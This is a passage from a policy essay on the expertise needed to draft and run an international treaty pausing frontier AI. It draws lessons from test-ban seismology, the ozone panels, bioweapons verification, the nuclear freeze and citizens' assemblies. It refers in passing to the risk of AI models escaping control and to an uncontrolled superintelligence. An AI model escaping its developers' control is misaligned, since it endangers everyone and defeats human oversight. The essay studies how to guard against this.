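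Their agreement lasted about five months. The United States exploded several more devices underground in October, and in January 1959 its negotiators reported that the network's threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than five. The same month, according to Hansard (1959), Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that new information cast doubt on the system.

When the experts met again that November, they fitted different formulas to data from the same explosions. With $Y$ as the explosion's yield in kilotons and $M$ as its seismic magnitude, they proposed

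$$M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y \ \text{(American)}, \qquad M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y \ \text{(Soviet)}.$$

At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they differ by more than half a magnitude, and small earthquakes are very common. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Soviet scientists had excluded the smaller explosions and the readings from some distances. American statisticians considered this indefensible. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

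In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American "epistemic community" with helping to create the international practice of nuclear arms control. An epistemic community is a network of experts with shared beliefs and a shared policy aim. This one consisted of several factions with some common ground. At Geneva, the physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter of RAND opposed one, but both accepted and presented the theory that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. They had no such common ground with their Soviet colleagues.

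AI risk experts have factions too. MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project recommend different treaties, but according to Adler, both groups can still be useful to negotiators. A bigger problem is that they disagree about whether people can control AIs at the level of top human experts, and neither group has proposed an experiment that the other would accept as settling the question.

American pessimism in 1959 about detecting underground tests proved wrong. The seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. The 1958 network would have worked better than its designers expected. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already left underground testing legal, partly because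 of doubts about detection, and states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty.

The two governments also nearly agreed on a limit that neither understood. In 1960 both accepted the idea of banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock carried the signal better, so the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviets. A compute threshold could also restrict developers unequally, since a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model for a developer with better methods.

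### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the test-ban talks had narrowed largely to how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would allow three visits. The United States lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) shows that these figures depended only loosely on seismology. In it, CIA director John McCone recorded a talk with William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency. Foster expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might eliminate as many as half. American policy then called for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be acceptable.

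Suppose 25 suspicious events remain, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always reveals a nuclear test:

| Secret tests among the 25 events | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 2 | 23% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but would still probably miss a single test. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could conduct one test or a few without being detected, but not a meaningful series. A scientist can calculate each percentage in the table, but not whether an 84% chance of catching a series is enough. Richards and Zavales call the acceptability of a monitoring system "ultimately a political question", and War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

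There were other political obstacles too. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev considered more than three inspections tantamount to spying. He also believed that the Americans had already offered two to four, after the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet minister twice, without an interpreter. Dean remembered offering eight to ten. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three. Kennedy might not have won two-thirds of the Senate for a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections the Soviets would accept.

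AI experts will be asked for numbers like this, such as how many surprise visits a pause needs. They can properly reply with a table showing the chance of detecting a violation for each number of visits, but a single answer such as "seven" would also decide how much risk their government should take.

### The ozone panels

In 1959, Soviet scientists defended the previous year's report almost as if it were a legal text. The Montreal Protocol avoids relying on an old report by requiring its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using new reports from expert panels. A scientific panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and a technology and economics panel studies whether industries can manage without the chemicals. The parties then decide what to do.

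This separation works well largely because the scientists can express their results in a unit that diplomats can use. The protocol gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential. One tonne of CFC-11 counts as one, while one tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten. Diplomats could write limits in these weighted tonnes without understanding the chemistry. AI has no comparable unit, because algorithmic progress keeps changing what a FLOP can achieve, so a science panel for a pause would have to keep revising its estimate of how much capability a FLOP represents.

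It was also easier to judge exemptions from the ozone treaty without reassessing the danger. For years the parties let manufacturers use CFCs in asthma inhalers, after the technology panel had considered whether patients had alternatives. The panel didn't need to revisit the atmospheric science, since a tonne of CFCs from inhalers did the same known damage as any other tonne. With AI, an exempt training run might itself cause the catastrophe. A technology panel could judge whether a hospital needs a larger model, but it couldn't judge an exemption for the secure government laboratory discussed earlier without deciding whether guards and fences address the danger.

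Even with a good unit, the panels did not end political disputes. In 2003 the parties failed to agree on how much methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, farmers could keep using, so they had to hold an extraordinary meeting the next year.

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992) explains how experts can nevertheless influence governments. Members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas counts the experts who worked on ozone as such a community. They wanted to protect people from ultraviolet radiation, believed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone, tested this with measurements from the ground, aircraft and satellites, and worked for controls on CFCs.

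The shared standards of evidence mattered most when they convinced a company that stood to lose money. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC maker, told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a large scientific review found that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production. No measurement has yet had that effect on a leading AI company. Amodei objects to a pause mainly because of rival governments, so a better measurement of AI's dangers would not answer his objection.

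Haas adds that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what such communities can achieve. The United States supported the ozone experts in 1987, but it does not now support those who want to pause frontier AI.

### Twenty-one measures and no protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, many governments wanted to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States doubted that verification was possible and would accept only a technical study. In this case, governments began separating the science from the politics in order to postpone their disagreement.

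Governments called the study group VEREX, short for verification experts. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) evaluates 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations, on criteria that include cost and the ability to tell forbidden work from permitted work. The group concluded that no single measure could make that distinction conclusively, but that some would strengthen the convention. It also examined five combinations of measures but noted that it was not proposing them as a verification system, because that was outside its mandate.

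That left the negotiators, who met from 1995 to 2001, to settle the hardest question, which was how much reliability to give up for privacy. VEREX had not been allowed to decide this. The negotiators' mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that were both "reliable" and "as non-intrusive as possible". Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, report that the last negotiating text had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed words. The chairman offered a compromise, but in July 2001 the United States rejected it as ineffective.

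Washington also worried about exposing its biodefence work, and American drug companies feared for their trade secrets. Britain, and the Netherlands with Canada, had told VEREX that their trial inspections at a pharmaceutical plant and a vaccine plant had not compromised commercial secrets. But two trials among friendly states could hardly reassure a whole industry about inspectors from rival states. The companies also had little to gain from a protocol, so they had little reason to accept even a small risk.

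Interactional expertise, a term from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, might have helped. It means knowing a field's language and reasoning well enough to discuss it with specialists, without being able to practise it. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, nine of these physicists compared written answers from Collins and from a real colleague. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

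But the biological weapons talks probably had a chairman who understood both fields. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired VEREX and then the negotiations, so he spent almost a decade discussing fermenters and sampling with specialists. The protocol failed anyway. Such a chairman can explain to each side what the other means, but can't make a government want inspections that it thinks will do more harm than good.

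### A mistake from each side

Interactional expertise is more useful against ordinary drafting errors. Finke, whose paper on exit conditions is among the most careful on the subject, calls relaxation conditions "a subcategory of reservation provisions" and uses that term for provisions covering any way of modifying a treaty after it enters into force. But Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty, aiming to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for that state.

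If China joined a pause treaty but declared that the cap would not apply to its military laboratories, that would be a reservation. A relaxation condition is part of the text that all parties accept, and it takes effect later for everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, and a pause treaty would probably do the same. A reader who followed Finke's definition could conclude that a ban on reservations outlawed relaxation conditions, or that each state could write its own relaxation conditions. Finke's recommendations don't depend on the label, so correcting the label would take one sentence.

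Treaty specialists have written few of the published pause drafts, so they have had fewer chances to make mistakes about AI. In the test-ban talks, a diplomat made the same kind of mistake about a technical subject. In February 1960 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin proposed rules for which tremors inspectors could investigate. The data had to place the tremor within an area of 200 square kilometres, and tremors deeper than 60 kilometres would be exempt, presumably because nobody can bury a bomb that deep.

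In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres under New Mexico. According to Richards and Zavales, the seismic data put it about 130 kilometres down, and the true site lay outside the area inspectors could have searched. Under Tsarapkin's rules a nuclear explosion would have counted as an earthquake. The rules were clear and sounded logical, but seismic waves travel at different speeds through the crust in different regions, so the estimates were much less accurate than the rules assumed. Ignorance may not fully explain the rules, since Soviet scientists had suggested a similar depth rule and Moscow wanted few inspections.

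American officials later made a comparable mistake with AI chips. Their export rules of October 2022 restricted advanced chips only if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test a year later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the modified chips. MIRI's definition of connected chips joins its three tests with "or", and changing that word to "and" would reopen the same gap.

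Lawyers can usually find legal mistakes in a draft easily before anyone signs it, by comparing it with the Vienna Convention. Technical mistakes may stay hidden until someone runs an experiment or a company exploits them. A pause treaty therefore needs AI experts at least as much after it enters into force as before, while lawyers can do more of their checking in advance.

### Bodies that could join the two fields

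The United Nations already has an expert body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which studied the Hugging Face break-in. According to Minkara, the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and its members serve until February 2029. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. In its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), the panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It promises updates and short briefs through the year, which suits a field where an annual report would soon be out of date.

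The AI panel resembles the ozone protocol's scientific panel, but the ozone panels report to parties that have a legal duty to review their controls. The AI panel, as the United Nations explains, presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that has no limits to adjust. Its mandate also creates some of the risk that VEREX faced, because a list of measures and their weaknesses would leave the hard choices to negotiators.

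The panel could avoid much of this problem by giving conditional answers. It can't recommend a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP without prescribing policy, but it could report how much more a developer could achieve under such a cap after three years, or how many inspections would give a 90% chance of finding a hidden cluster of a given size. Negotiators could then decide for themselves what chance of detection to require.

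American opposition is harder to overcome. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour. The panel could still inform most of a treaty's members, but the United States may ignore it, and American companies, which lead the field, hold much of the data the panel needs.

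The panel is also a scientific body, so it would need partners who know treaties. One possible partner is the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which published the study by Revill and colleagues. They suggest a "VEREX 2.0" expert group for biological weapons, open to all parties and drawing on scientists, industry and civil society. They also warn that even the best verification tools are of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking them. An AI version of the group could include chip engineers, former inspectors and treaty lawyers. Unlike the original VEREX, it could be allowed to propose complete packages of verification measures, stating how likely each package is to miss a violation and what secrets it would expose.

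National AI safety institutes know how to test models, but their existing network leaves out China. Independent researchers such as Trager and Harack at Oxford combine AI with international relations, and MIRI's team has taught itself a good deal of arms control. These independent researchers can draft quickly and publish their mistakes for others to correct, but no government has to answer them or show them classified evidence.

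Most pause designs depend on the United States and China, the two governments in the new dialogue. If the dialogue sets up a technical group, its scientists will probably face the pressure that their predecessors faced in 1959, when each delegation could find a reason to reject the other's data. Both sides could reduce that risk by agreeing, before new results arrive, on which measurements to use, which data to exclude and what finding would make them change a limit.

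## What non-specialists can contribute

Treaty lawyers and AI researchers could write a pause treaty, but they couldn't run one by themselves or decide for everyone else that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Specialists in other fields, elected representatives and ordinary citizens could do much of the remaining work without knowing about treaties or AI.

### Auditors, legislators and citizens

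An auditor would check a chip registry in two directions. They would look in the data centre for each listed chip to check that it exists. They would also start from delivery notes and electricity bills and look for matching entries in the registry, which shows whether anyone has left chips out and is the better way to find a hidden cluster. Chip supply specialists would look for other gaps, such as an overstated failure rate, because they know what rate to expect. If a factory makes 10 million chips a year and reports that 12% were faulty when only 10% were, 200,000 working chips go uncounted.

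Labour lawyers could protect whistleblowers from dismissal and arrange severance pay for researchers whose work a ban would end. Translators would catch differences in meaning between a treaty's language versions, which are usually equally binding. For example, Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a clause that lets a training run go ahead once it is "safe" could seem, in Chinese, to require only physical and computer security.

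All of these specialists eventually need someone who knows AI. The auditor can report that 1,000 chips are missing, but not how dangerous a model trained on them could be. The labour lawyer can't say which research the ban should stop. The translator can point out that *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", but choosing between them requires a view on whether the danger comes from thieves or from the model.

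Legislators can fund inspectors, pass the implementing act on time and question ministers in public when an inspection report is late. In Britain, the government has to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before it ratifies them, and the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification by voting against it. Legislators can't tell by themselves whether a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP is still as strict as when they approved it. A few may acquire interactional expertise after years on a relevant committee, but the rest will depend on advisers.

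Citizens can report an employer they suspect of violating the treaty, notice when their government misses a promised deadline, and vote that government out. They can also say what chance of a model escaping they would accept, even though they can't estimate that chance themselves.

### Questions with no expert answer

The safety case worked through earlier allowed each approved training run a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a model escape. If an international body approves 50 runs a year for 20 years, and every run is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one escape is

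$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A statistician can calculate that figure but has no special authority on whether a 9.5% risk is acceptable. Someone with a dying child might accept it in exchange for faster medical research, while someone else might refuse any risk that strangers had chosen for them.

The burden of proof raises the same difficulty. Experts can estimate how often a rule would stop safe training runs or allow dangerous ones, but not how much benefit is worth giving up to prevent one dangerous run.

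Economists can likewise estimate who would lose from a pause, but not who deserves compensation. Owners of idle chips could at least argue in court that the government had taken their property. A technician who loses a job, or a patient who waits two more years for a drug, would have no such claim unless legislators created one.

Another question is who gets a vote. Only the United States and China would start with a seat on MIRI's council. They have about a fifth of the world's people, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. A small council can act quickly, which is a good reason to have one, but that doesn't show that the other four-fifths of the world's people should accept it.

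### Can citizens judge risks they don't understand?

One objection is that people can't say what risk they accept if they don't understand the numbers. Many would react similarly to a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over the 1,000 runs above, the higher risk gives a 63% chance of at least one escape.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who study a question together and make recommendations. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, set the bounds of emergency powers in advance, and review afterwards whether officials stayed within them. For example, it could decide what should count as an emergency under MIRI's draft, which lets one official change the limits temporarily. Xiyue would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, because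 that takes speed and specialised knowledge.

South Korea tried something similar with nuclear power. In 2017 the government halted construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and let citizens decide whether to resume. Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500, of whom 471 took part to the end. They studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. At first, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to abandon them and 36% were undecided. In the final vote 59.5% chose to finish them, and the government resumed construction.

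A small majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The participants treated two reactors as a separate question from the future of the technology, much as a pause treaty has to separate one training run from AI in general. Their task was easier in one respect, because engineers have decades of records on reactors, while AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe can differ tenfold. An assembly could recommend what governments should do while that disagreement lasts, even though it couldn't settle it.

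EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a technical university in Lausanne recruited an assembly on AI. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers picked 40 of them by weighted lottery, aiming to match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

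The 40 met over two weekends in November 2025. They questioned experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and agreed on 20 proposals. The proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In an exit survey, participants rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they viewed AI more favourably than before.

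These results show that untrained people can produce detailed policy in four days, but nobody tested whether they can judge probabilities. Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered and were available. A professor from the centre gave the opening lecture, and one proposal is to fund AI research long term, with EPFL named among the recipients. The participants' high ratings for neutrality don't rule out influence they didn't notice.

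In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals is mainly about that. An assembly on a pause would need a much narrower question, such as "What chance of escape should the treaty allow?" It might also need to meet more than once. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain set up a permanent assembly, which could return to such questions as the evidence changed.

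### What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults held this view, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63%, in February, before the summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

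Many people also support a pause when pollsters describe one. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. The question did not mention costs or other countries.

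In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. But the proposal combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't measure support for either one alone.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

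Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% must therefore have agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to a ban. Perhaps they thought standards would be enough to keep companies from building such AI, or that such AI was still far off, and a treaty drafter would need to know which.

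Pollsters have also asked about a narrower treaty, which would set a red line by banning lethal autonomous weapons rather than pause frontier AI. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults briefings and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 74% favoured such a treaty, with an agency to enforce it, down from 81% the year before.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to compare pairs of invented regulations that differed in their aims, who ran them and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules overall, by a much smaller margin. But Chinese respondents preferred national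 rules and Americans had no clear preference, so international rules have the least public support in the two countries that most pause designs depend on.

### From "too fast" to treaty terms

Some people who say AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with Anthropic's six-week delay, while others might accept only a halt lasting decades. None of these surveys asked people to choose a compute threshold, a notice period or a condition for ending the pause.

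People also want conflicting things from AI policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. A treaty that holds both countries to the same limit would slow AI, but the United States could lose its lead. Politicians can therefore quote the poll selectively to support or oppose such a treaty.

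People also disagree about who should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "None of the above". Among people who named an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. This is somewhat encouraging for treaty supporters, but respondents did not know who would belong to such a partnership or what it could do.

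### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, a short text that turned a general fear of nuclear war into a specific demand. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Forsberg had learned about weapons while working as a typist and then an editor at a peace research institute in Stockholm, and later studied defence policy at MIT.

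People could repeat the demand for a nuclear freeze after hearing it once, and it applied equally to the United States and the Soviet Union. Local campaigners also put the freeze to a vote. On the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, 59% of voters in three districts of western Massachusetts supported it. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. That June, up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and by the end of the year voters had approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums.

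Specialists pointed out problems that the short text did not address. Satellites could detect missile tests and silos, but not activity inside a warhead factory, so a ban on production would be hard to check. A freeze would also have preserved existing imbalances. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, aimed largely at Western Europe, while the 572 missiles NATO planned in response were not due to start arriving until late 1983. A ban on production could also stop a government from replacing worn-out missiles with ones that were safer or harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

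Forsberg had a good answer on verification. She argued in *Scientific American* in 1982 that a complete stop is easier to monitor than a limit, because even one new missile is then evidence of cheating. A ban on all new AI training has the same advantage over a cap. Her answer on the imbalance in Europe was weaker, because the text gave the Soviet Union no reason to remove missiles it already had.

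Polls in 1982 put support for the nuclear freeze at around 70%, but most people opposed it when pollsters asked them to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat undetected or would end up ahead. Congress also wavered. The House of Representatives passed a heavily amended freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and three weeks later voted 239 to 186 to fund the new MX missile. At least 80 members must have voted for both. The Senate set the resolution aside that October.

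The two governments never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they went further and agreed to destroy the SS-20s and the new American missiles in Europe. Supporters of the freeze credit public pressure with persuading Reagan to negotiate, while its critics think the agreement came from deploying the new American missiles, which a freeze would have blocked. Both probably helped, but historians still disagree about how much.

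An AI campaign could copy Forsberg with a demand such as "no training run larger than any completed so far". Inspectors could check this more easily than a promise to develop AI responsibly. But campaigners would have to explain early on that the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve, which was not true of a freeze on missiles.

### ControlAI and Parliament

ControlAI is a London campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, who helped draft the 2023 treaty. It began with legislators instead of voters. Its staff brief British MPs and members of the House of Lords in person, then ask them to sign a short public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed. The signatories warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

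Briefings suit a subject that few legislators have had time to study, and they can produce support faster than a mass movement. But the statement is less specific than Forsberg's demand. A government could satisfy it with mandatory testing, although ControlAI's own 2024 plan proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence. A signature therefore shows that a politician is worried, but not that they would vote for a pause. British legislators also can't bind American or Chinese companies abroad, so their main influence would be on what their own government asks for in negotiations.

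A useful next step would be to ask the signatories whether they would accept specific terms, such as foreign inspectors in British data centres or a limit that applied to the Ministry of Defence.

### Questions to ask of any draft

Forsberg's demand said what the two countries should stop doing but left most of the terms to negotiators. The announcement about military AI after November's Shenzhen meeting left out even more. A reader doesn't need special training to notice such gaps, and can look for them in any draft by asking:

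1. What exactly does it forbid, and could two honest readers disagree about whether a particular project is allowed?
2. Does it bind governments' own laboratories as well as companies?
3. Who checks, and can the government under suspicion keep them out?
4. Would inspectors discover a violation before the violator had finished?
5. What happens after a violation, and can the violator veto it?
6. Who can change the limit, and does it stay the same, loosen or tighten if they can't agree?
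7. Who pays for the pause, and did they have a say?
8. What ends it, and who decides that the time has come?
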